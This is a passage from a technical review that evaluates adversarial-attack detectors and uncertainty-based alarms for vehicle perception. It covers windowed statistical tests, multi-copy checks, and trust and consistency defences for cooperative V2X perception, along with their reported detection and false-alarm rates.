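They tested 23 adversarially trained networks from a public collection, using general photographs. For each image, they measured the gap between the highest and lowest entropy that their attacks could reach. On CIFAR-10, the average gap ranged from 15% to 40% of the full entropy scale, excluding one network whose result they considered unreliable. On ImageNet, it ranged from 20% to 33%. One of the smallest gaps on CIFAR-10 came from a network that was highly uncertain about most clean images, so its uncertainty would probably be of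 little use to a driver.

In another test, attacks lowered the uncertainty of photographs from unfamiliar classes. For five of six networks, the AUROC for separating these from familiar photographs fell from 0.82–0.84 to 0.64–0.68. For the sixth, it fell from 0.84 to 0.35, far worse than guessing. The training seems to have helped most of these networks, since similar attacks can make the uncertainty scores of undefended networks useless. But an AUROC of 0.65 is a weak basis for an alarm, and the test did not cover attacks that cause a wrong label.

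Galil and El-Yaniv found that adversarial training gave a network little protection against their attack. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) reports that an adversarially trained model looked robust under standard attacks, but attacks aimed at entropy exposed its poorly calibrated probabilities. Adversarial training therefore appears to help, but how much depends heavily on the network and on what the attacker is trying to change.

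Vashagh and Razavi-Far applied the idea to the detector itself. They left the original classifier unchanged and trained a second network, the verifier, on attacks designed to fool both. The alarm sounds when the verifier gives a low probability to the classifier's label. This table shows the share of adaptive attacks it caught:

| Image set | Limit on each pixel, 5% false alarms | Limit on each pixel, 1% false alarms | Limit on total change, 5% false alarms |
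|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 38.8% | 21.5% | 2.7% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 41.7% | 24.8% | 2.4% |
| STL-10 | 46.9% | 29.0% | 62.0% |

The verifier's performance depended almost entirely on training on adaptive attacks. Without that training, its AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.82 to 0.01. The trained verifier did far better than the older scores, but its training covered only attacks that limit the change to each pixel. On two of the three image sets, it was almost useless against an attack that limited the total change. Even its better results came with a false-alarm rate far too high for a car.

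### Why strong detection claims need scrutiny

Tramèr (2021) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detecting an attack and classifying the attacked image correctly are closely linked tasks. In this theorem, a detector is a classifier that may also reject an input. It is robust on an image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every altered image within ε of x.

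One can turn such a detector into a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2. Suppose an attacker changes x into x̂, at most ε/2 away. The new classifier runs the detector on x̂ and, if the detector accepts x̂, uses the resulting label. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of x̂ for an image x′ that the detector accepts, and uses the label of x′.

The search always succeeds, because the original x is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. Whichever image the search finds, its distance d from the original is limited:

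d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

Within that distance, the detector correctly labels every image it accepts, so the label of x′ must be right. The argument resembles the result that an error-correcting code able to detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

The classifier is impractical because searching all the nearby images would take far too long. But it needs no more training data than the detector, and lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than lack of computing power. Claiming 90% robust detection at ε = 8/255 is therefore about as ambitious as claiming 90% robust classification at 4/255. The best classifier of the time reached about 79% at 4/255 on CIFAR-10.

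Tramèr converted the claims for 14 published detectors in this way, and the claims for 12 of them implied a classifier far better than any known. One detector's results implied at least 75% accuracy under conditions where the best classifier reached 30%. The results for the detector by Feinman and colleagues implied at least 43%, where the best classifier reached 36%. The most likely explanation is that the researchers tested weak or fixed attacks and treated the results as if they covered every attack.

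The conversion subtracts the false-alarm rate, the rate of missed attacks and the ordinary error rate from 100%. For Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier on CIFAR-10, under attacks that can change each pixel only by a limited amount, this gives about 31%. That is well below the 79% for classifiers, so their modest result is at least plausible.

The theorem does not rule out robust detection. A surprising claim could be a real breakthrough, and detection may still be easier in that it works for changes up to twice as large. The theorem also does not apply directly to adversarial patches, because researchers usually measure a patch by the area it covers, and that measure does not obey the inequality used in the proof. If one small patch separates image A from B and another, elsewhere, separates B from C, turning A into C may take a single patch that covers most of the image. Nor does the theorem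 address whether an alarm can catch attackers who do not try to evade it.

### What an adaptive test must include

A detection rate is evidence about adaptive attackers only if the attack targets the complete alarm: the network, the score, the method of combining pixels or frames, and the threshold. After fixing the threshold τ, developers should try several attacks with different objectives, because the first attack designed for the dropout detector failed to defeat it. The verifier's results show that these attacks should include kinds of change that were absent from the detector's training.

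Researchers also need evidence that the attack works. Feng and colleagues re-examined a Bayesian network that reportedly kept 97% accuracy on digits under an iterative attack. After they corrected numerical errors in the attack, the network's accuracy was 2.2%. They recommend checking for such errors and allowing larger changes to the image. If a detector still catches nearly everything when the attacker can change the image almost at will, the attack is probably faulty.

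The results should count only images that fool the network and stay within the permitted change. They should give the detection rate at a stated false-alarm rate; Carlini and Wagner suggest 1% at most, and a car would need a far lower rate. The tests should include photographs as well as digits, because several defences that worked on digits failed on photographs. For a vehicle, the attacker also needs realistic access, such as a printed patch seen throughout the vehicle's approach or full control of a shared message. In a separate test, the attacker should try to raise the uncertainty on clean scenes, and the results should include how many extra alarms per hour the attacker can cause.

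## Judging several frames and signals together

An attacker who keeps every frame's uncertainty below the threshold τ may still raise the average over many frames. Suppose clean frames score 0.30 on average, τ is 0.42 and every attacked frame scores 0.40. No attacked frame sets off the alarm, and many clean frames score just as high. Ten scores of 0.40 in a row would be much more unusual if clean frames' scores were independent. A rule that requires three flagged frames would miss this attack, because none of the ten scores exceeds τ.

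Averaging helps because it partly cancels out chance variation but not the effect of the attack. The average of n unrelated scores has a standard deviation √n times smaller than that of a single score. The table assumes that scores follow a bell curve, the attack raises them by half a standard deviation, and the false-alarm rate is 5%.

| Frames averaged | Detection rate, unrelated frames | Detection rate, correlation of 0.8 between frames |
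|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 13% |
| 10 | 47% | 14% |
| 25 | 80% | 14% |

Video is probably closer to the last column over short periods. If every pair of frames has a correlation of 0.8, averaging cannot raise the detection rate above 14%. In real video, frames further apart in time are less correlated, so frames several seconds apart add more information, but the car has to wait for them.

### How far the car travels while it waits

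At 10 frames a second, a window of 10 frames takes one second to fill, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres in that time. A window of 50 frames takes five seconds and 69 metres. In the AdROD road test, the printed patch began to hide the stop sign at about 12 metres. The car would cover that distance in less than 0.9 seconds, reaching the sign before the camera had recorded ten attacked frames.

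The software can repeat the test after each new frame, using the latest ten, so it can raise the alarm before the whole window is under attack. Two frames into an attack, a fifth of the window is attacked, and the share grows as the attack continues. The delay therefore depends on how well the test detects an attack when the window contains both clean and attacked frames. AdROD's check for objects that suddenly disappear needs only three frames, but a vanished sign is much stronger evidence than a slightly raised score.

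### How USAD compares two sets of images

*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that gives one verdict on a whole window of inputs. The test needs a reference set of clean images and the features that the network computes for each image in its next-to-last layer, but no examples of attacks. It uses two measures of uncertainty other than entropy: the spread of the features across the window, and how much adding faint noise to the images changes those features.

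To measure spread, the software computes the similarity of every pair of images from their features a and b:

similarity = exp(−‖a − b‖² / h²)

Identical features have a similarity of 1, and very different ones a similarity near 0. The constant h sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The spread V of a set is 1 minus the average similarity of its pairs, and the statistic is the squared difference between the two sets:

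(V of the reference − V of the window)²

If pairs in the reference set have an average similarity of 0.6 and pairs in the window have an average of 0.3, the spreads are 0.4 and 0.7 and the statistic is 0.09. Because the difference between the spreads is squared, an unusually tight cluster of features also raises the statistic.

For the noise measure, the software makes 200 copies of each image, adds different random noise to each copy, and records how the features vary together. It then compares these patterns in the window with those in the reference set. Zhou and colleagues expect attacked images to react more strongly to the noise, because many of them lie close to the boundary between two classes. They combine both statistics into one number T, giving less weight to a statistic that fluctuates a lot on clean data or largely repeats the other.

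A permutation test turns T into an alarm. The software pools the reference images and the window, deals them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and computes T again. It repeats this R times. If the window is clean, the real division should be no more extreme than the random ones, so

p = (1 + number of random divisions with T at least as high) / (R + 1)

Zhou and colleagues use R = 100 and raise an alarm if p is at most 0.05. This happens when no more than four of the 100 random divisions reach the real value, so the false-alarm rate is at most 5/101, or just under 5%.

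With separate one-second windows, that is still up to 180 false alarms an hour. A stricter limit needs more random divisions, because p cannot fall below 1/(R + 1). Limiting false alarms to one in 100 hours would take about 360,000 divisions per window. Each division only requires adding up similarities that the software has already computed, but 360,000 is a large number for a test that has to run every second.

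### Full windows, mixed windows and adaptive attacks

On CIFAR-10, USAD caught every window of ten images when all ten were attacked. An older test that compares average features caught 29.2% of these windows. The attack was projected gradient descent with a pixel budget of 4/255. The last column shows results for a version of the attack that was also designed to lower T.

| Images in window | Distance at 50 km/h, 10 frames a second | Older test | USAD | USAD, adaptive attack |
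|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 m | 29.2% | 100% | 81.8% |
| 20 | 28 m | 48.6% | 100% | 99.8% |
| 50 | 69 m | 83.2% | 100% | 100% |

Windows of 50 also gave nearly perfect detection on ImageNet at this strength. Weaker attacks were harder to detect. With a budget of 1/255, a strong combination of attacks called AutoAttack still fooled the CIFAR-10 network, and USAD detected only 29.8% of windows of 50.

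Mixed windows are a better guide to the start of an attack. For windows of 50 images, the detection rates were:

| Share of images attacked | USAD | Spread alone | Noise response alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.6% |
| 40% | 90.0% | 99.8% | 14.2% |
| 20% | 35.0% | 77.8% | 6.6% |
| 0% (false alarms) | 3.8% | 6.0% | 5.6% |

With a fifth of the window attacked, ten images are adversarial. USAD caught ten such images every time when they filled a short window, but only 35.0% of the time among 40 clean ones. A longer window can therefore make a sudden attack harder to detect. The analysis by Zhou and colleagues implies that, for k attacked images in a window of m and a reference set of n, the strength of the evidence grows roughly with

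n · k² / (m · (n + m))

For k = 10 and n = 100, this is 9.1 with a window of 10 and 1.3 with a window of 50. Developers could run short and long windows at the same time, but each additional test adds false alarms.

Long windows are more useful when attacked frames keep arriving at a low rate. With a tenth of the images attacked and a larger pixel budget of 8/255, detection rose from 65.0% with 50 images to 96.1% with 1,000. A car would need 100 seconds to collect 1,000 frames, during which it would travel 1.4 kilometres at 50 km/h. A window of 50 images with only one attacked was flagged 5.0% of the time, no more often than a clean window would be. This is a problem for detecting false signs, which may need to fool the car only once.

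The combined test was harder for adaptive attacks to evade than either of its parts. Attacks aimed at spread alone reduced detection with ten images to 18.6%, and attacks aimed at the noise response alone reduced it to 38.8%. These attacks took only five steps, which is very few for an attacker who has to fool both the network and the detector, so the results may be weaker than they look.

Zhou and colleagues also ran a longer attack, with 200 steps per image. USAD's detection rate for windows of 50 fell to 44.8%, from 100% under the shorter attack. The single-image detector they tested in the same way caught none. The attack gave a fixed weight to evading the detector, so an attacker who adjusted that weight might do better.

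### Consecutive frames break the guarantee

The permutation test controls false alarms only if clean images are exchangeable, meaning that their order and grouping carry no information. Images drawn at random from CIFAR-10 meet this condition, but ten consecutive frames from a moving car do not, because they show almost the same scene.

Near-identical frames would also cause false alarms, besides weakening the test. Suppose the reference images come from many different drives and have an average similarity of 0.6, while ten consecutive clean frames have a similarity of 0.95. Their spreads are 0.4 and 0.05, so the spread statistic is about 0.12, higher than the 0.09 in the attack example. Random divisions mix the ten frames with the reference images and give much lower values, so the alarm would sound on nearly every clean window.

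A developer could avoid this by comparing whole windows with whole windows. The software would compute T for many clean one-second recordings from separate drives and set the threshold from those values, as in conformal calibration. Each recording would then count as one example instead of ten. But ordinary windows differ a lot, because the features hardly change while a car waits at a red light and change quickly when it turns a corner. An attack would have to stand out from that variation. Using the previous few seconds as the reference would fit the current street better, but driving into a tunnel might then set off a false alarm.

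Zhou and colleagues tested the method on video, using 65 clips of people applying eye make-up or practising archery. It detected 81.5% of attacked 40-frame clips and gave no false alarms. The comparison clips were clean footage of the same activity, and a car would need similarly well-matched footage of its surroundings. Even 65 clean comparisons without a false alarm would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 4.5%.

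Harmless changes can also trigger the test, since it responds to any difference in spread or noise response. CIFAR-10.1 is a later set of photographs that other researchers collected to resemble CIFAR-10. With thresholds meant to give 5% false alarms, the noise statistic flagged 7.77% of clean windows from the new set and the spread statistic flagged 9.75%. After Zhou and colleagues raised the thresholds to allow 1% false alarms on the new photographs, both statistics still caught more than 99% of attacked windows. This is encouraging for small changes that developers can anticipate, but it may not hold for fog, which changes an image far more than a new batch of similar photographs does.

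The computation needed for the noise statistic is another obstacle. At 10 frames a second, 200 noisy copies per frame mean 2,000 additional network runs every second. Halving the number of copies made little difference to the detection rate, but with only 50 copies the rate fell from about 50% to 35% in a test with ten images. The spread statistic needs no additional runs, but it is easier to evade.

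### Several versions of one image

Altered copies of a single frame avoid the wait for a window, although they still take time to process. Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet (2026), in *AEGIS*, combine such copies with two other methods:

- A discriminator, which is a network trained on labelled examples, sorts images into clean ones and five kinds of attack.
- An instability check makes ten copies of the image with changes such as flipping, blur, shifts or compression. It measures how often the predicted label changes, how much the copies disagree, how similar their features are at two layers, and how high their entropy is.
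- An evidential classifier turns these five measurements into a verdict and an uncertainty score.

The AEGIS test used 10,000 clean test images and 50,000 attacked ones from Tiny ImageNet, a collection of 64-by-64-pixel photographs. The overall AUROC was 0.921. It was highest for single-step pixel attacks (0.961) and lower for patches (0.910) and for rotated or distorted images (0.883). If the scores for clean and attacked images followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.910 would mean catching about 60% of patches at a 5% false-alarm rate and about 12% at a 0.1% rate.

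The discriminator by itself caught 89.6% of attacked images and rejected 3.8% of clean ones. On a camera running at 10 frames a second, that would be about 1,370 false alarms an hour. The discriminator had trained on the same five kinds of attack, so its detection rate may be lower for others. The full system's AUROC fell to 0.865 on a combination of pixel changes and rotation that was absent from training.

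To find out what each part contributes, Boughdiri and colleagues removed or replaced the parts one at a time:

| Version | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 0.921 |
| Ordinary softmax instead of evidential classifier | 0.858 |
| No discriminator | 0.875 |
| No altered copies | 0.881 |
| No instability measurements | 0.887 |
| No defence (baseline) | 0.802 |

The evidential classifier made the largest difference, 0.063. This figure measures the benefit of using evidential uncertainty instead of softmax within the complete system, so it does not show how well an uncertainty threshold would perform alone. The losses from the four changes add up to 0.183, more than the total gain of 0.119 over the baseline, so the parts' contributions depend on one another and cannot simply be added.

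It is also unclear how the evidential classifier learns to name five kinds of attack, since Boughdiri and colleagues write that it was trained only on clean images. They suggest using AEGIS in a low-speed shuttle that slows down or stops when uncertainty is high, but they did not measure how fast AEGIS runs or test printed patches. They also do not report an attack designed to keep the altered copies consistent.

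### Disagreement as a reason for doubt

GuardAI, an EU research project on AI for vehicles, drones and mobile networks, has measured what altered copies of an input add to evidential uncertainty. *Report on adversarial, context-aware and anomaly detection techniques* (Pikoulis, Mavrokefalidis and Lalos, 2026) describes the project's method, which runs an existing evidential network on several altered copies. The method calculates a conflict score, which rises when the evidence for a class varies between copies or when one copy strongly supports two classes. It then scales down the total evidence without changing the predicted class.

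In the earlier example of a stop sign altered to read "yield", the uncertainty u was 3 divided by a total of 100, or 0.03. If conflict between the copies reduces the total to 10, u rises to 0.3. If all copies give the same strong evidence for "yield", u stays at 0.03.

On handwritten digits, the standard evidential network accepted 60 to 70% of attacked images at the highest attack strength, while the conflict-aware version accepted fewer than 20%. Deliberately altered copies of each image worked better than repeated dropout runs. The tests used only standard pixel attacks and random noise, so they don't cover an attacker who also tries to make the copies agree.

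Savva, Demirel and colleagues (2026) report in *Enhancing Resilience, Efficiency, and Trustworthiness of Edge AI in Safety-Critical Systems (GuardAI)* that the conflict-aware method reduced the share of accepted adversarial inputs by up to about 90% across several datasets. They also describe GUIDE, which adds a small evidential network to an already trained network. GUIDE learns from progressively noisier images how quickly its uncertainty should rise. It accepted at most 5% of attacked images, with an AUROC above 0.9485, on general photographs, house numbers and pictures of weeds.

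GUIDE also rejected about 13% of ordinary images. At that rate, a car's system would flag about 4,700 clean camera frames an hour. None of these GuardAI uncertainty results comes from driving data.

### When a second signal helps

If two alarms each catch 80% of attacked frames and flag 5% of clean ones, the benefit of combining them depends on whether they make their mistakes on the same frames.

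| Rule | Independent mistakes: detection, false alarms | Identical mistakes: detection, false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Sound if either alarm does | 96%, 9.75% | 80%, 5% |
| Sound only if both do | 64%, 0.25% | 80%, 5% |

If the two alarms make mistakes independently, requiring both to go off reduces false alarms from 1,800 to 90 an hour. Fog could remove much of that benefit by raising both scores together. If a clean frame that sets off one alarm has a 60% chance of setting off the other, both go off on 3% of clean frames, which is 1,080 false alarms an hour.

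The choice of rule also changes the attacker's task. If both alarms have to sound, the attacker can avoid detection by silencing one. If either is enough, the attacker has to silence both, but can cause many false alarms by triggering just one.

Adding a signal can also make detection worse if it contributes more noise than information. When Zhou and colleagues added the older comparison of average features to USAD as a third statistic, detection in windows of 50 fell from 76.9% to 61.1% at a pixel budget of 1/255. Similarly, in the mixed windows, spread alone did better than spread combined with the noise statistic.

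Signals computed from the same image are especially likely to fail together. GuardAI's researchers compare object detection with segmentation. For each box, the software checks whether the most common pixel label inside it matches the object's class. If nine of ten boxes match, the image scores 0.9. Pikoulis and colleagues found that attacks often lowered this score sharply even when detection accuracy remained fairly high. But the software checks only the boxes the detector draws, so a stop sign that the detector misses does not lower the score. Software could also look for segmented signs without a box, although an attack on layers shared by both tasks might remove the sign from both outputs. Pikoulis and colleagues think the most important next step is to test attacks that preserve agreement between the tasks.

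An attacker has to do more to fool a system with separate sensors. With random noise on both a visible-light camera and an infrared camera, Savva and colleagues report an object-detection score of 16.23 out of 100 for visible light alone and 20.89 for both cameras. Using both cameras also had an advantage without noise, when the scores were 39.87 and 53.31. The test did not measure whether an alarm could recognise the attack.

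A patch designed for both cameras largely removed the protection. The optimisation scored each candidate patch by its success rate on the camera it fooled less often, so a patch that fooled only one camera scored poorly. Pikoulis and colleagues report that the resulting patch suppressed detection in visible light, in infrared and in the combined output, though somewhat less in infrared. The cameras' failures were not independent under an attack aimed at both, even though the two fail for different reasons in darkness or glare.

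## Perception shared between vehicles

A patch that fools both cameras on one car may have no effect on a car across the junction, which views the scene from a different position. But the receiving car has to trust the other vehicle's measurements, so a false message can cause an error even if no one interferes with the receiving car's own sensors.

### How one false message changes the result

Vehicles can share raw laser points, features or detections. If they share raw points, the receiving vehicle converts every scan to its own coordinates, merges the scans into one cloud and runs a detector on it. False points enter this cloud like any others, and the detector usually has no information about which vehicle sent them.

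When vehicles share features, the receiver aligns their grids and combines them cell by cell. Suppose one value in a cell rises with the evidence for a car, and the network draws a box if the combined value exceeds 0.5. If four honest vehicles send 0.1 and an attacker sends 4, the mean is 0.88 and a phantom car appears. If the honest vehicles send 1 for a real car and the attacker sends −2, the mean falls to 0.4 and the car disappears. Taking the maximum instead of the mean would keep the real car in this example, but it would also keep the phantom.

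Neither averaging the shared features nor taking their maximum is safe, because real features have many values per cell. In *All Vehicles Can Lie*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) attacked two of five vehicles in V2X-Sim, a simulated dataset of vehicles that share laser scans. Average precision, the per-class score behind mAP50, fell from 79.6 to 16.5 out of 100 when the receiver averaged the features, and from 78.6 to 27.2 when it took the maximum. A car using only its own sensor scored 56.4, much better than either method under attack.

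With finished detections, the receiver matches boxes that seem to show the same object and merges them. Redmill and Srinivasan (2025), in *Misbehavior Detection in Uncertainty Aware Object Level Cooperative Perception for Motion Planning*, weight each box by the inverse of its variance:

x = Σ(xᵢ / σᵢ²) / Σ(1 / σᵢ²)

The method works well when the stated variances are accurate, and on recordings from real connected vehicles it improved average precision by 27.4% over standard merging. But suppose an honest vehicle places a car 20 metres ahead with σ = 1 metre, while an attacker places it at 24 metres and states σ = 0.2 metres. The inverse-variance weights are 1 and 25, so the merged position is 23.8 metres. The merged σ is just under 0.2 metres, so the false result appears about five times as certain as the honest measurement.

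Redmill and Srinivasan also discard very uncertain boxes, and this filter would remove the genuine box before the false one. But they compute a trust score for each vehicle before merging. In simulation, these scores excluded a vehicle that reported a non-existent car and another that had its own position wrong.

### What the receiver can measure

| Vehicles share | The receiver can compute | The receiver cannot check directly |
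|---|---|---|
| Raw points | any uncertainty score, for one scan or the merged cloud | whether the points came from a real scan |
| Features | uncertainty of the merged output, or of each sender's features decoded alone | the scan behind the features |
| Detections | how well the boxes from different vehicles agree | how the sender's network reached its result, or its real uncertainty |

A low uncertainty score is weak evidence that shared data is safe if an attacker chose the numbers that produced it. If vehicles share detections, the attacker can write a high confidence into the message. If they share features, the attacker has to find values that make the receiver's network produce confident detections, which is realistic for someone with a copy of the network.

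The receiving vehicle can compare data from different sources. An attacker controls one message but usually not what the other vehicles see, so disagreement between vehicles may reveal an attack even when the merged output has low uncertainty.

### TUQCP: sturdier outputs, but no alarm

In *Uncertainty Quantification for Collaborative Object Detection Under Adversarial Attacks*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) propose TUQCP, which adds uncertainty estimates to shared detection in three steps.

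In training, the software first picks two of six participants at random and alters the messages they share, using 25 steps of projected gradient descent to increase the detector's classification errors. The detector then learns to find the correct bounding boxes despite the altered messages.

A new output branch predicts a standard deviation σ for each box coordinate. It learns from the same kind of training penalty used in other detectors that predict box variance. This penalty also trains the rest of the detector, so it can change the boxes as well as their uncertainty.

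Conformal calibration then multiplies σ by a constant to give a range around each predicted coordinate, as the adaptive cruise control did for distances. The software chooses the constant so that about 90% of the ranges in a held-out set of scenes contain the true coordinate. The 90% guarantee covers only scenes like those, and an attacker can send data that doesn't resemble them.

Huang and colleagues tested TUQCP on V2X-Sim, whose scenes last 20 seconds and contain five frames per second. For DiscoNet, a network that merges features, average precision was:

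| Version | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 70.8 | 25.3 |
| With predicted σ | 68.8 | 40.9 |
| With predicted σ and adversarial training | not reported | 45.1 |
| Complete TUQCP | 54.5 | 47.7 |

The main result is an 80.41% relative improvement in accuracy under attack, averaged over five networks and two standards for how closely a predicted box must match the true one. With the looser standard, the gains were between 12 and 24 points.

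Most of DiscoNet's gain came from adding the predicted σ, which lowered its score on clean scenes by only two points, while the complete method lowered it by 16. It is unclear why calibration should improve accuracy, since multiplying σ by a constant does not move the predicted boxes. The difference between 45.1 and 47.7 may just reflect variation between training runs.

Even with the improved accuracy, a car that can recognise the attack might do better by ignoring every message. In other tests on V2X-Sim, cars using only their own sensors scored between 56 and 64, though those tests used different networks, so the comparison is rough.

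TUQCP does not recognize altered messages. Huang and colleagues set no threshold on σ and report neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate. Their results show that TUQCP makes the detector more robust to altered messages, but not that its uncertainty distinguishes them from unaltered ones. The training could even make an alarm less effective, because it aims to reduce the estimated uncertainty under attack. Lower uncertainty is appropriate if the predicted boxes become accurate, but many of them remained wrong.

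TUQCP's uncertainty estimate, σ, also seems far too small even on clean scenes, which makes it a weak basis for an alarm. Huang and colleagues report an average training penalty of 467 under attack and 417 without one. Part of that penalty is the squared error divided by 2σ², which would average about ½ if σ described the errors well. An average of 467 implies typical errors of about 30σ, although a few extreme boxes could account for much of this.

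The attacker in these tests knew the network but tried only to make the boxes or labels wrong. An attacker who also lowered σ would be a harder test.

### Disagreement between vehicles

Vehicles can be compared by having them share maps of which ground is occupied and which is free. If a sender reports a car where another vehicle has measured empty road, at least one of them is wrong. CAD, a defence published in 2024, looks for such conflicts between vehicles' maps and then checks the final detections against the merged map. It can detect a nonexistent object even when the object is reported with high confidence, but only where another vehicle can see the same place.

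Disagreement between vehicles also makes sharing worthwhile. If a car behind a lorry receives a report of a cyclist in front of the lorry, the report contradicts the car's own detections but may well be true. Tao, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *GCP* that earlier checks can mistake such reports for attacks because those checks treat the receiver's view as equally reliable everywhere.

GCP multiplies each disagreement by the receiver's confidence at that location. A mismatch of 1 counts as 0.9 on open road, where the receiver's confidence is 0.9, but as 0.1 behind the lorry, where its confidence is 0.1. This reduces the penalty for honest reports about the receiver's blind spots, but also gives an attacker more freedom there. GCP therefore also traces doubtful boxes back through the previous five frames. A small network trained on normal vehicle movement reconstructs each path, and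 a poor reconstruction raises the sender's anomaly score.

Tao and colleagues tested this with an attack that concentrated its errors where the receiver saw poorly. Average precision on V2X-Sim was:

| Setting | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Sharing, no attack | 80.5 |
| GCP | 76.6 |
| GCP, location check only | 69.2 |
| ROBOSAC, an older consensus check | 68.1 |
| GCP, movement check only | 66.0 |
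| Own sensor only | 64.1 |
| Sharing under attack, no defence | 54.8 |

Both checks were necessary against this attack. However, these are accuracy figures, and Tao and colleagues do not report how often GCP flags an honest vehicle. False alarms are foreseeable because GCP penalizes every doubtful box that it cannot trace back. A child who has just stepped out from behind a parked van has no earlier path, yet a report of that child may be the most valuable one a sender ever makes.

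### A threshold that adjusts itself

*CP-uniGuard* (Hu, Tao and colleagues, 2025) compares what the receiver detects alone with what it detects after adding data from a group of senders. The agreement score is near 1 if the two results match and near 0 if they conflict. If a group scores too low, the software splits it in half and tests each half, repeating until it has isolated the suspect senders.

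The receiver adjusts the threshold based on recent scores. It keeps one list of scores from groups that passed and another from groups that failed. It then moves the threshold part of the way towards the midpoint between a high percentile of the passing scores and a low percentile of the failing scores. In tests, the threshold settled at around 0.4 from a wide range of starting values.

Hu and colleagues present a proof that this threshold limits both kinds of error to chosen rates, but they confuse a percentile with its complement. Suppose the scores of honest groups are spread evenly between 0.4 and 1, those of attacked groups are spread evenly between 0 and 0.4, and the permitted error rate is 5%. The 95th percentile of the honest scores is 0.97 and the 5th percentile of the attacked scores is 0.02, so the threshold is their midpoint, 0.495. It flags 16% of honest groups, even though a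 threshold of 0.4 would produce no errors.

Their bound on the overall chance of error is also much weaker than they state. For n vehicles, m attackers and error rates α and β in each group test, it is

(α + β) · m · ⌈log₂ n⌉

With 100 vehicles, ten attackers and α + β = 0.01, the formula gives an upper limit of 70% on the error rate, not the roughly 2% they report. The real error rate could be far lower, but the formula does not establish that.

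Another problem with the adjustment is that the threshold starts to move only when both lists contain enough scores. Without attackers, the list of failed groups fills only through false alarms, so the threshold can adapt to fog only after the system has wrongly flagged several honest groups. Hu and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker who knows the recent scores could stay just on the accepted side of the threshold, and that a fault in the receiver's own sensor could make honest senders look malicious.

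The defence still worked well in their tests. On V2X-Sim, it restored average precision under attack from 44.2 to 80.4, close to the 81.8 without an attack. On DAIR-V2X, a dataset recorded on real roads, it raised average precision from 36.6 to 58.3, compared with 59.4 without an attack. Hu and colleagues state that the group test's error rates are below 5%, but do not report them by attack or dataset. Finding one attacker among five vehicles took 1.71 seconds on a server, and a car at 50 km/h would travel 24 metres in that time.

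### When no vehicle is trusted

GCP and CP-uniGuard both rely on the receiver's own view. If someone has deceived the receiver's laser scanner, an honest sender's data will conflict with the scanner's, and the sender may look like the attacker. Yu and colleagues instead compare each frame with the previous one, measuring similarity as the number of matching boxes divided by the number of distinct boxes across the two frames. Similarity averaged about 0.8 between clean frames and rarely exceeded 0.3 under attack.

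If similarity falls below a threshold, the software divides the vehicles into two groups in each frame and tests each group against the last good result. A random group contains none of k attackers with a probability of about 2⁻ᵏ. If η is the share of tests that vehicles pass, the estimated number of attackers is

m = log₂(1/η)

For example, m is 2 when a quarter of the tests pass. The software also updates the probability that each vehicle is honest. A vehicle whose groups always fail ends up with a probability of zero. Later groupings are only partly random, because the software puts the most suspicious vehicles together.

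With five vehicles, this method identified every attacker, usually within about two to four frames. In most settings it flagged no honest vehicles, but when two of the five vehicles were attackers, it wrongly flagged 6% of the honest ones. Larger groups took much longer, about 100 frames with 15 vehicles and up to 500 with 20. At V2X-Sim's five frames per second, that is about 20 seconds and up to 100 seconds, by which time many of the vehicles would have driven out of range.

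The method assumes that the first frame is clean, which an attacker could exploit by starting before the receiver joins the group. A slow attack might also go undetected, because if an attacker moved one car's apparent position slightly in each frame, every frame would probably stay similar to the one before it.

An attack on a single object may be even harder to detect. If the previous frame had 20 boxes and an attacker hides one, the other 19 still match, so the similarity is 19/20, or 0.95, which is higher than the average for clean frames. These tests used attacks that damaged much of the scene, so they do not show whether the method can detect a single hidden object, such as a cyclist.

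### Keeping a separate record for each object

*Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) addresses this problem with SABER, a trust estimator. Suppose a vehicle reports 20 objects correctly in every frame and lies about one. When all its reports are pooled into one trust score, 95% of them count as correct. Waiting longer does not help, because the proportion of false reports stays the same.

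SABER keeps a broad trust score for each vehicle but also follows each pair of vehicle and object. A running total S for the pair changes with each frame:

S = max(0, previous S + ℓ)

The step ℓ is positive if the vehicle omits an object it should be able to see or reports one that has no support, and negative otherwise. If such errors normally occur in 10% of frames and the aim is to detect a rate of 60%, an error adds ln(0.6/0.1), or 1.79, to the total and a correct report subtracts 0.81. The total therefore keeps growing only if errors are frequent.

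When S reaches a limit, the software compares the vehicle's reports about that object with those of the other vehicles. It excludes the suspected vehicle from that second group, so the vehicle's reports cannot be used to confirm themselves. If the other vehicles provide no clear evidence either way, the software gives the comparison no weight. The lowest trust score for any object under examination then caps the trust in the vehicle as a whole.

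Liu and colleagues tested SABER on simulated scenes with three to five vehicles, one of which sent false reports about one to three objects for ten frames. The table gives results at fixed thresholds when the false reports concerned a single object. MATE is an older estimator that pools all reports. The false-alarm rate here is the share of honest vehicles flagged at the end of the attack.

| Attack | SABER: detection, false alarms | MATE: detection, false alarms |
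|---|---|---|
| Removed box | 90.3%, 3.5% | 97.2%, 14.5% |
| False box | 100%, 5.6% | 11.4%, 10.1% |
| Object removed through features | 85.9%, 1.3% | 94.7%, 26.0% |
| False object through features | 87.6%, 1.4% | 34.3%, 20.7% |

MATE detects more removals, but it also wrongly flags many honest vehicles. Making it stricter by quadrupling its penalty for disagreement raised its detection of false boxes to 35.6%, but also raised its false-alarm rate to 32.0%. ROBOSAC, which checks for agreement across the whole scene, flagged 3.9% of attackers that removed an object through features and 3.5% of honest vehicles. CP-uniGuard also scores whole scenes, so it may have a similar weakness despite its high average precision.

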